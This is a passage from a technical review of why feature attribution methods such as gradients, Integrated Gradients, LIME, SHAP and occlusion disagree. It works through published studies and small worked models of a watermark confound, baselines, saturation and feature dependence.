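The same applies to Krishna and colleagues' comparison between datasets. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and they suggest that this is because a longer list of features allows more possible orders. For random rankings, the expected rank agreement falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit. They also found that disagreement was as strong or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression, which they take as a sign that disagreement may increase with model complexity. Two kinds of model are weak evidence for a trend, although one would expect this direction because several of the methods give identical scores on a linear model.

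Koenen and Wright later repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found low agreement on rank-based measures. For each feature, such as age, they then correlated the scores that two methods gave it across all defendants, and averaged these correlations over the features. By this measure, the gradient-based methods other than the plain gradient ones agreed well.

Both results can be true at once. In a linear model, changing the baseline from zero to the average person changes every defendant's score for age by the same amount. The correlation across defendants stays at 1, but the shift can move age from the top of a single defendant's ranking to the bottom. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. Knowing this helps in interpreting the disagreement, but the top feature in a user's single heatmap still depends on the baseline.

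#### Text

In AG News, each word is a feature, and Krishna and colleagues set $k = 11$, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so two methods rarely put the same word in the same position. Random rankings of 44 words would match even less often, with an expected rank agreement of 0.02. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs and reached 0.61 for Gradient and Gradient×Input.

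On ordinary models, the two families did rank features differently. The gradient-based methods had high rank correlations with each other. Even Integrated Gradients, which correlated least with the rest of its family, correlated more with them than with LIME or KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with each other than the gradient-based methods did. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4.

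#### Photographs

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed far better than they had on text. Their rank correlation was 0.90, and the other five measures ranged from 0.82 for signed rank agreement to 0.95 for feature agreement. But the gradient-based methods had very low rank correlations with each other, such as 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME and KernelSHAP to superpixels but compared the gradient-based methods pixel by pixel, so the two figures do not show that perturbation-based methods are more consistent on images. The superpixels were the regions that annotators had drawn for PASCAL VOC, usually only a few per photograph. KernelSHAP is also closely related to LIME, so strong agreement between them on a few large regions is not surprising.

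The correlation of 0.001 is also hard to interpret, because Spearman's coefficient gives every pixel the same weight, including the thousands of background pixels whose scores are close to zero and whose order is nearly arbitrary. Two heatmaps may therefore look alike to a person and still correlate poorly. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also belong to the two groups of methods that disagreed on the tabular data. Krishna and colleagues conclude only that disagreement may vary with how finely one divides the image.

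The image experiments never compared a gradient-based method with a perturbation-based one. That would require adding up the pixel scores of, say, Integrated Gradients within each superpixel and comparing the totals with LIME's scores. The ranking of superpixels could depend on whether the totals use signed or absolute scores. If a superpixel has two pixels with scores of 3 and −3, its total is 0 with signed scores and 6 with absolute ones, so it could rank last or first.

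This gap matters because later papers often cite the study for a general claim about disagreement. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that the median rank correlation across its methods and tasks was below 0.5. The February 2022 version of Krishna and colleagues' paper does not contain this median, and a single figure would poorly describe results that range from 0.001 to 0.90.

None of the models had a planted confound either. Some may have relied on an accidental one, as the Fisher vector classifier did on the horse tags, but there was no known confound to check the heatmaps against. The study therefore shows how often methods agree on ordinary models, but not whether they agree more or less when a model relies on a watermark, or which method to believe when they disagree.

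### How people choose between methods

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between explanations. They showed 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the neural network on COMPAS. For each pair of methods, they picked the defendant on whom the two methods' rankings correlated best. Even so, participants said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

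When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases in which it was an option and Gradient×Input in only 7%. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or a more recent paper, neither of which concerned the explanation on the screen. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, 12 either relied on a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

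About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one explanation were that it fitted their intuition better. This is a poor rule for finding confounds, because a model's reliance on something like a watermark is counterintuitive. If one heatmap marks the dog and another marks the watermark, a user who trusts the more sensible-looking one will miss the model's reliance on the watermark.

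If the methods agreed, users wouldn't have to make this choice, and many people treat agreement as a good sign. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, argues that agreement makes an explanation less likely to be an artefact of one technique, though it doesn't prove that what the model learned is correct or causal. The argument is weaker for agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, because both estimate Shapley values. It also holds only if nobody has trained the model to make the methods agree.

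### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did just that. They left the attribution methods alone and changed how they trained the network. Normally, training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss $\ell_{\text{task}}$, which measures how badly the network predicts the labels. They added a term that rewards the network when Gradient and Integrated Gradients give similar scores:

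$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(\phi^{a}, \phi^{b}) + (1 - \mu)\, p(\phi^{a}, \phi^{b})\big]$$

Here $\phi^a$ and $\phi^b$ are the two methods' scores for a training example, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ their Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts against accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the reward between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, but its description and its results fit the minus sign.)

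Schwarzschild and colleagues used both correlations because each can miss something. They rank by absolute score, so two explanations with the same magnitudes but different signs have a Spearman correlation of 1, while their Pearson correlation can be strongly negative. In most of their experiments they set $\mu$ to 0.75. Training needs the derivative of the whole loss, so they chose Gradient and Integrated Gradients and replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation.

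They trained networks on three tables with six or seven features each: Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity. On California Housing with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on unseen data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, one from each family, rose more, from 56% to 79%, even though neither method was part of the loss.

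The starting value of 87% is puzzling because Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along the path, so they probably left out the factor $x_i - x'_i$ that turns this average into a contribution. If so, they trained for agreement between two measures of sensitivity, and the first gain would be less impressive than the gain for SmoothGrad and LIME.

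#### The cost in accuracy

The networks gained agreement but lost some accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on test data for $\mu = 0.75$, with a logistic regression for comparison.

| Dataset | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| California Housing | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
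| Electricity | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 73.3 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy drops by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the drop acceptable as long as the network still beats logistic regression, since a user who wants consistent explanations could otherwise use the simpler model. On California Housing, the margin over logistic regression is small. The network keeps less than a third of its original advantage at $\lambda = 0.75$, and its accuracy falls to 80.3%, below logistic regression, at $\lambda = 0.5$ with only the Pearson correlation in the reward ($\mu = 0$).

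They also tested whether the reward makes the networks more linear. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along any path. To measure linearity, they took planes through three random data points and fitted a linear function to the network's output on each plane. The fitting error fell as $\lambda$ rose, so the networks became more linear. But a standard penalty on large weights reduced this error by a similar amount and hardly improved agreement, so being more linear in this sense is evidently not enough to make the methods agree.

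#### Whether the explanations stay informative

Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the reward might produce explanations that agree but are meaningless. To check this, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which carry no information about the label, and trained networks with and without the reward. They counted how often at least one random feature appeared among the top five. In a random ranking, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

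On Bank Marketing and Electricity, the reward never made this more frequent for any of the six methods, and sometimes made it much less frequent. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, the frequency fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. On California Housing, the frequency rose for five of the six methods. Four of these increases were small, but for SHAP it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. Schwarzschild and colleagues see no systematic increase and conclude that the reward doesn't corrupt the explanations. This is fair for the general pattern, but they don't explain the exception of SHAP on California Housing.

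The test assumes that a trained network ignores the random features. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not check this, though they could have shuffled those features and seen whether the output changed. Neural networks can learn chance patterns in their training data, and if a network did so, an attribution method that ranked a random feature in the top five would be describing the model correctly. A drop in how often random features appear there could then mean either that the methods had become more accurate or that the network had stopped using the noise.

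More importantly for confounds, the test shows whether useless features stay near the bottom of the ranking, but not whether a shortcut stays near the top. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test for this. Doing so would require a dataset with a planted confound, networks trained with and without the reward, and a measurement of how much each network relies on the confound. One could then check whether methods that agree still rank the confound highly.

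They claim only that agreement makes the choice of method matter less, not that it makes a model easier to interpret, and their results support this. They also show that training for agreement can produce it, even between methods that come from different families and that the developer never included in the loss. The added loss term depends only on the two sets of scores, not on how the output changes when someone removes a feature, so a network could do well on it whether or not it relies on a watermark. A user therefore has reason to ask how the developer trained a model before counting agreement as evidence about it.

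## Three small models in which the methods disagree

Agreement scores do not show why two methods disagree. The reason is hard to find in a trained network because nobody knows in advance what attribution each feature should get. A model with two features and a one-line formula avoids this problem. In the three models below, $s$ is a genuine feature, such as how much the animal looks like a dog, $w$ is the strength of a watermark, and $f$ is the model's dog score.

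### A linear model with two baselines

In the linear model $f = s + 3w$, a picture with $s = 2$ and $w = 1$ has a dog score of 5. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value agree on a linear model if they share a baseline, so the table has one row for each baseline. Each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The last two columns show the same animal without the watermark ($w = 0$).

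| | $s$, with watermark | $w$, with watermark | $s$, without | $w$, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution, baseline (0, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

On the watermarked picture, the watermark contributes more than the animal when the baseline is (0, 0) and less when it is (0, 0.5). The model and the picture are the same in both rows, so the baseline alone reverses the ranking.

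Both baselines are valid. A watermark strength of 0.5 is the average over a collection in which half the pictures have the watermark, as in Clark and colleagues' confounded set. The score of 1.5 is therefore relative to an average picture, and the score of 3 is relative to a picture with no watermark.

The choice of baseline matters even more for pictures without the watermark. This model gives them a lower dog score because the watermark is missing, but a zero baseline also lacks the watermark, so its absence gets zero attribution. A user who looked only at attributions for unmarked cats would find no sign that the watermark matters, although the model relies on it equally in every picture.

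Koenen and Wright show the same effect in a small neural network trained on simulated data. One feature has a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 1. Its contribution averages about 2 when measured from zero and about 0 when measured from its own mean, and the second baseline makes the feature look irrelevant for a typical case.

Sarpong and Commey argue that such dependence is a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present one result as the true one. They also consider an all-black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. For a watermark, though, the average image is a flawed baseline because it contains a faint copy of the watermark. To test whether a model relies on the watermark, the appropriate baseline is the same picture without it, but a user can make that copy only after suspecting the watermark.

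### A model that reaches a ceiling

Another model is $f = \min(1, s + w)$, with $s = 0.6$, $w = 0.8$ and a baseline of (0, 0). The sum is 1.4, so the score is capped at 1.

| Method | Family | $s$ | $w$ | How $w$ gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradient-based | 0 | 0 | above the ceiling, a small change has no effect |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | 0.43 | 0.57 | the slope is 1 for the first 1/1.4 of the path, so 0.8/1.4 |
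| Occlusion | perturbation-based | 0.2 | 0.4 | the score drops from 1 to 0.6 |
| Shapley value | perturbation-based | 0.4 | 0.6 | average of 0.8 (added first) and 0.4 (added second) |

The methods' families do not explain their disagreement here. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are the closest pair, differing by 0.03, although they come from different families. Integrated Gradients differs by 0.57 on the watermark from Gradient, which is in the same family.

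Gradient gives zero because the output is flat at this input, a problem known as saturation. This can also happen without a hard ceiling. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the gradient is 0.034 and Integrated Gradients gives 0.993.

The other three methods differ only in how they handle the overlap between the features. On its own, $s$ would add 0.6 and $w$ would add 0.8, but together they add 1, so their contributions overlap by 0.4. Occlusion subtracts the full 0.4 from each feature's contribution. The Shapley value subtracts 0.2 from each, and Integrated Gradients divides the 0.4 between them in the ratio 3 to 4, the same ratio as their separate contributions.

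LIME can land anywhere between occlusion and the Shapley value. Suppose it fits its linear model to all four combinations of present and absent features, without a penalty on complexity, and multiplies a combination's weight by $q$ for each absent feature. The watermark's coefficient is then

$$0.4 + 0.4\,\frac{q}{1 + q}$$

When $q = 1$, the coefficient is 0.6, the Shapley value. As $q$ approaches 0, LIME uses only small changes to the original picture, and the coefficient approaches 0.4, the occlusion value.

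If both features are at full strength, $s = w = 1$, either one alone is enough to produce the maximum score. Gradient and occlusion both give the watermark 0, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give it 0.5. A user who compared only Gradient with occlusion would find perfect agreement between the two families and wrongly conclude that the watermark does not matter.

#### When the sign depends on the rest of the picture

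In this model the watermark always helps, but how much it helps depends on what else is visible. In a real network, such a mark can help in some contexts and hurt in others. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. Then they hid random parts of cat pictures and measured how adding the marker changed the cat score.

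The marker raised the cat score when the visible parts gave little evidence of a cat, and lowered it when the evidence was strong. This may be because the marker rules out a bird but also suggests a dog. Occlusion, which uses only the complete picture, then gives the marker a negative score, while the Shapley value can be positive. These two perturbation-based methods can therefore give opposite signs even with the same baseline.

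Nagarajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the least core, another rule from game theory. It divides the full score $v(N)$ so that every group of features gets at least what the group would score alone, minus a slack $\varepsilon$ that is as small as possible. If $C$ is everything in the picture except the marker, $C$ must get at least $v(C) - \varepsilon$, so the marker's share $x_D$ satisfies

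$$x_D \le v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon$$

Occlusion gives $v(N) - v(C)$, so the least core can exceed that value only by the slack. On most of 100 cat pictures, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

They also found natural examples. In one, adding the fire to a partly hidden photograph of a stove, where the visible parts already gave strong evidence of a stove, lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still gave the fire 3.60, and the least core gave it 0.85. They selected regions with such a reversal, so the examples prove that it happens but not how often. They say the Shapley value gives too much credit. That is fair if the question is about the complete picture, but the fire raises the score when little else is visible, and an average over contexts should include that.

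### A watermark that always accompanies the feature

The third model is $f = s$, so it ignores the watermark. In the data, however, $w$ always equals $s$, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The example is a picture with $s = w = 1$.

The Shapley value now depends on how the user fills in missing features. One common way draws them from the data independently of the present features. The other uses conditional expectations, so it fills them in only with values that occur together with those of the present features.

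| Features present | Output, filled in independently | Output, conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $s$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $w$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where $w$ is present and $s$ is missing. Filled in independently, $s$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With conditional expectations, $w = 1$ implies $s = 1$. The resulting Shapley values for the watermark are

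$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25$$

The conditional version gives the watermark 0.25, although changing the watermark cannot affect the output. It also gives $s$ 0.25, whereas the independent version gives $s$ 0.5.

Two other models fit the same data perfectly: $f = w$, which uses only the watermark, and $f = (s + w)/2$, which uses both features.

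| Model | Independent: $s$, $w$ | Conditional: $s$, $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f = s$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $f = (s + w)/2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $f = w$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional version gives these three models the same scores, because it never uses an input on which they differ. Its scores reflect how informative each feature is, and $w$ is as informative as $s$. The independent version gives the three models different scores, because it reflects how much each model relies on each feature. This requires evaluating the models on pictures that contain $s$ without $w$ or $w$ without $s$, which never occur in the data. That is harmless when the model is a formula, but a trained network may behave erratically on such pictures.

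*GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where attribution methods agree, also shows that dependence between features can make the methods disagree about a feature that enters a model linearly, even when the model contains no interactions. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Janzing and others that the two kinds of Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. They conclude that "the Shapley value" of a feature is not a definite number until the researcher says how the missing features were filled in.

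### Noisy gradients and random samples

Trained networks add causes of disagreement that these formulas do not have. One is noise in the gradient. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so occlusion at $x = 1$ gives almost 1. Its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, varies between −9 and 11 over tiny changes in $x$. The gradient at a single point therefore gives the correct local slope but is a poor guide to the feature's overall effect.

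Sarpong and Commey report that gradients in deep networks come to resemble white noise as layers are added. SmoothGrad reduces this noise, but its scores then describe a neighbourhood of similar pictures instead of the picture itself. They also summarise attacks in which a barely visible change to a picture substantially changes the gradient-based heatmap but hardly changes the prediction.

Perturbation-based methods avoid gradients, but most of them rely on random samples. Shapley values, for example, can be estimated by adding the features in random orders and averaging their effects. In the model with the ceiling, adding $s$ first gives 0.6 to $s$ and 0.4 to $w$, while adding $w$ first gives 0.2 to $s$ and 0.8 to $w$. A single random order ranks the features wrongly half the time. With ten orders, the ranking is wrong if at least eight start with $s$, which happens 5.5% of the time. With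 a hundred orders, the ranking is almost never wrong in this model, but an image has many more features and requires more samples.

### Altered pictures unlike the training data

More samples don't help when the altered pictures mislead the model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain scan classifier that detected a tumour in the full scan but predicted a healthy brain when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Blacking out patches generally pushed its predictions towards "healthy".

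They call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs, $p'_c$, and on clean inputs, $p_c$:

$$\sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

The measure is 0 if the class frequencies stay the same. With natural logarithms, a two-class model whose predictions shift from an even split to 78% for one class has a bias of about 0.17.

Training a model on altered inputs can reduce the bias, but it works better for some models and data than for others. After such training, the remaining bias was 0.0007 for brain scans, 0.027 for chest X-rays and 0.022 for breast tissue images. It was between 0.005 and 0.007 on three medical tables. For a language model that answered medical exam questions, it was still 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on another.

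Such a bias can make a perturbation-based method understate a watermark's importance. Suppose a picture has 16 patches and the watermark fills one of them. Removing the watermark lowers the dog score by 0.6, and the other 15 patches have no real effect, so occlusion should put 100% of the attribution on the watermark. If blacking out any patch lowers the dog score by a further 0.3 because the picture looks strange, the watermark gets 0.9 and each other patch gets 0.3. The watermark's Attr% falls to 17%, although it still ranks first. A gradient-based method that never blacks out a patch would not show this drop.

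Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear transformation to its class scores. They fit this transformation so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the clean inputs. On the brain scans, LIME then tended to give less weight to the patches at the border, where tumours are less likely.

They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations improved on sufficiency, the drop in the model's confidence when only the top-ranked features remain (smaller is better). However, MCal trains the model to keep its prediction when features are missing, so the drop should shrink even for a poor ranking. The change in LIME's heatmaps is better evidence that missingness bias had affected the attributions, but the corrected scores describe a model with the transformation added, not the original classifier.

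### Patch boundaries and fillings

The result of a perturbation-based method also depends on where its patches begin and end. If a superpixel contains a watermark that raises the dog score by 0.4 and some grass that lowers it by 0.3, removing the superpixel may change the score by only 0.1. Putting the watermark and the grass in separate superpixels would reveal the larger effects. A pixel-level gradient map has no such boundaries, so the two maps can disagree about the watermark simply because the perturbation map combines its effect with that of the grass.

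Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied these choices in a network that marks flooded areas in radar images. The dataset has about 450 images of 512 × 512 pixels. They used one model and one method, a form of occlusion, and varied only the patches and what they filled them with. The patches were squares with sides of 8, 32 or 128 pixels, or superpixels of similar size.

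Larger patches received larger scores, since they remove more of the image, but they often mixed narrow rivers with the surrounding land. The filling had an even stronger effect on what the heatmaps seemed to show. Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fillings:

- the lowest value in the image channel
- the average value of the background, meaning land
- a random value typical of the patch's surroundings
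- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

In one group of images with wide rivers, filling patches with the background average made water count as evidence for the flood prediction and land as evidence against it. Shuffling the pixels instead gave the opposite signs. Filling patches with the lowest pixel value gave positive scores nearly everywhere, with higher scores on land than on water. Water is dark in radar images, so this filling made patches of land look similar to water.

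To see which heatmaps matched the model, Schlegel and Hänsch removed the highest-scoring regions first and used the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the network still found the water. With the lowest-value filling, the score stayed near 0.8 at first. It fell clearly only after 60% to 70% of the regions were gone in the groups of images with the most water, and only after 85% to 95% in two groups with less water. With the background average, the score dropped to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals in the wide-river images, and within the first 10% in images with tiny spots of water.

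This is good evidence against the lowest-value filling. It is weaker evidence for the background average, because the deletion test replaced water with the average of the background, which is nearly the same operation. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network mistook the noise for water. A test of a perturbation-based method therefore depends on the choice of filling, as the method itself does. Schlegel and Hänsch do not recommend one filling in general.

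### Simulations with known effects

So far the disagreements come from choices within a method or from what the method computes. Koenen and Wright tested how much of the disagreement between well-known methods comes from what they compute. They sorted the methods into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | the response to a small change |
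| Fixed reference | Gradient×Input, LRP | contribution compared with zero or another built-in baseline |
| Chosen reference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | contribution compared with a baseline the user picks |
| Shapley-based | GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP | contribution compared with the average over the data |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backward through the network, and DeepSHAP averages its results over many baselines. All four groups use gradients or a backward pass, so gradient-based methods compute at least four kinds of quantity.

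The researchers generated data in which each feature adds a known amount to the outcome:

$$Y = \beta_0 + g(X_1)\beta_1 + \dots + g(X_p)\beta_p + \text{noise}$$

One experiment used 200 networks trained on 12 features, four each with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. For each feature, it measured the correlation between each method's attribution scores and the true effects $g(x_j)\beta_j$ over 1,000 test cases. The methods with a chosen reference and the Shapley-based methods followed the true effects closely, as did SHAP, which treats the model as a black box. Gradient×Input did well on linear effects but poorly on non-linear ones. For continuous features, the correlations for Gradient and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero.

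A second experiment, in which only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, reversed part of this result. Each method had to rank those 10 features highest. When the effects were linear, Gradient separated them from the other 10 almost perfectly, while the methods with a single chosen baseline did much worse.

In a linear model, a feature's gradient is the same for every case, so it cannot reflect how the feature's contribution varies between cases. It does distinguish a coefficient of 1 from a coefficient of 0. A useful feature whose value equals its baseline, however, contributes nothing in that case and falls to the bottom of a ranking by contribution.

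The simulations support Koenen and Wright's view that baselines are the main cause of disagreement, but only for models without interactions, because the simulations excluded the other possible causes. The features' effects simply added up, so they could not overlap as they do in the model with the ceiling. In such additive models, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are identical for the same baseline. The simulated features were also uncorrelated, which rules out disagreement caused by duplicated features such as the watermark.

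### The argument that methods should not be expected to agree

Attribution methods that estimate different quantities can give different scores without any of them being wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes attribution methods as estimating either local sensitivity or a contribution relative to a baseline or set of perturbations that the analyst defines. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same baseline, path, set of perturbations and rule for missing features. Otherwise, they write, it "reflects the choices, not the model". They add that it would be strange if a plain gradient map and KernelSHAP agreed.

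They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, for example pixels in both cases.
2. Compare the baselines and the rules for filling in missing features.
3. Estimate the sampling error of each method by comparing it with a much longer run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after everything in steps 1 to 3 matches.

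*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things but draws a different lesson. If a network's explanations look unstable under Grad-CAM++ but stable under LayerCAM, a related method, averaging the two results does not settle whether to deploy the network. The paper therefore recommends that researchers try several methods and always name the method behind a claim, as they would name a statistical test.

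#### How much this explains

The argument fully explains the linear model. Once both users state their baselines, they have nothing left to disagree about, and step 2 would reveal the cause immediately.

The protocol works less well for the model with the ceiling. Occlusion and the Shapley value use the same output, features, baseline and filling there, and neither has sampling error. They pass steps 1 to 3, so the protocol would report their difference as substantive, even though under the principle it would reflect only the choice of perturbations.

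The principle is also too strong, because this difference does carry information about the model. For two features, the Shapley value minus the result of occlusion is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s, w) - f(s, 0) - f(0, w) + f(0, 0)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the interaction between the features. It is −0.4 in this model, which gives the observed difference of 0.2. If the features did not interact, the two methods would agree exactly, so a difference between them with the same baseline shows that the watermark's effect depends on the rest of the picture.

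Different quantities can still produce the same ranking. If the coefficient 3 in the linear model is replaced with $c$, the watermark ranks first when $c > 2$ with the zero baseline and when $c > 4$ with the baseline of 0.5. The baselines give different top features only when $c$ is between 2 and 4. Above 4, the model relies on the watermark heavily enough that both rank it first. It is therefore reasonable to hope that methods agree about a dominant confound, although saturation can prevent this, as it did for Gradient and occlusion at $s = w = 1$.

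Krishna and colleagues found a split among gradient-based methods on tabular data, which fits the argument well. Their results on text fit less well, because Integrated Gradients' word rankings were closer to Gradient's than to KernelSHAP's, even though Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both divide a prediction among the inputs. Different baselines or fill-in values might explain this, but nobody has shown that they do.

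The argument also becomes harder to test as it includes more choices. Each of the five fillings for the radar images defines a slightly different quantity, so the opposite signs do not contradict each other in that sense. But a user who wants to know whether the network relies on water still has to decide which filling to use. For a watermark, the clean copy of the picture is a natural choice, but the choice remains open when there is no such copy.

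### What the impossibility theorems prove

Researchers sometimes cite a result from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) as proof that attribution methods must disagree. The result concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores.

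Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user decides from the scores whether the model behaves in a certain way, such as whether its output rises with a feature near the current input. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. For random guessing, the two add up to 1. Their theorems show that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, tests based on a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing in the worst case.

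A small example shows how this can happen. Compare two models of the watermark:

$$f_A = s + w, \qquad f_B = s + w + 5w(1 - w)$$

The extra term in $f_B$ is zero at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. For a picture with $w = 1$ and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value therefore give the watermark a score of 1 in both models. But fading the watermark slightly, to $w = 0.9$, lowers the dog score by 0.1 in $f_A$ and raises it by 0.35 in $f_B$.

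Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to say whether fading the watermark lowers the dog score. The attributions are the same for both models, so the user answers yes with the same probability $p$ for both, whatever rule they follow. The sensitivity is $p$ and the specificity is $1 - p$. These add up to 1, so the user does no better than chance, even though Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree perfectly here.

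The theorems still allow these scores to be useful for some questions. In both models, completely removing the watermark lowers the dog score by 1, which equals the watermark's attribution score. The two numbers match because the watermark does not interact with $s$. In the model with the ceiling, the Shapley value is 0.6, but removal lowers the dog score by 0.4.

The theorems also do not cover methods that lack completeness. Gradient is one of these. Its scores are 1 for $f_A$ and −4 for $f_B$, which give the correct answer to the question about fading. Occlusion is not complete in general either, since its scores for the model with the ceiling add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

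The theorems are about what a user can conclude from one method's scores, and they hold even when every complete and linear method gives the same scores. They therefore do not imply that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey infer that it is, after summarising the result as showing that no method can be linear, complete and faithful to the model at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) interprets the result as being about very complex models, which a linear summary could not be expected to capture, and presents its own impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Complexity makes the problem worse, but even $f_B$, with only one bend, can mislead a user about the effect of fading.

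Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that simply evaluating a model many times can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients at answering a clearly defined question, such as whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. For $f_A$ and $f_B$, two evaluations are enough, one at $w = 1$ and one at $w = 0.9$.

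## A watermark that helps the model without predicting the label

The last of the small models ignored a watermark that was informative about the label. A suppressor is the reverse case, a feature the model uses even though it carries no information about the label. Most methods from both families then agree, but it is easy to misread what they agree on.

Take two pixels from a picture with a translucent watermark. One shows the animal's fur through the watermark, and the other shows the watermark over a plain background. The strength of the watermark, $d$, varies from picture to picture and has nothing to do with the animal. Let the label $y$ be a number that is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and let the pixels be

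$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

where $y$ and $d$ are independent standard normal variables. (Both are relative to their averages, so $d = 0$ means a watermark of average strength.) The background pixel $x_2$ says nothing about the animal, but the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts it from the fur pixel and recovers $y$ exactly. With the fur pixel alone, the best possible guess is $x_1/2$, which leaves half the variance of $y$ unexplained. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of features to introduce suppressors.

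For a picture with $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, the pixels are 3 and 2 and the output is 1.

| Method | Family | $x_1$ (fur) | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | gradient-based | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | gradient-based | 3 | −2 |
| Occlusion | perturbation-based | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, filled in independently | perturbation-based | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional expectation | perturbation-based | 1.25 | −0.25 |

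The first four methods agree perfectly because the model is linear and they share a baseline. They assign 40% of the absolute attribution to a pixel that is not associated with the label.

The conditional version gives the background pixel a smaller score, but not zero. The expected output is 0 when neither pixel is known, 1.5 when only $x_1$ is known, 0 when only $x_2$ is known and 1 when both are. The two Shapley values are therefore

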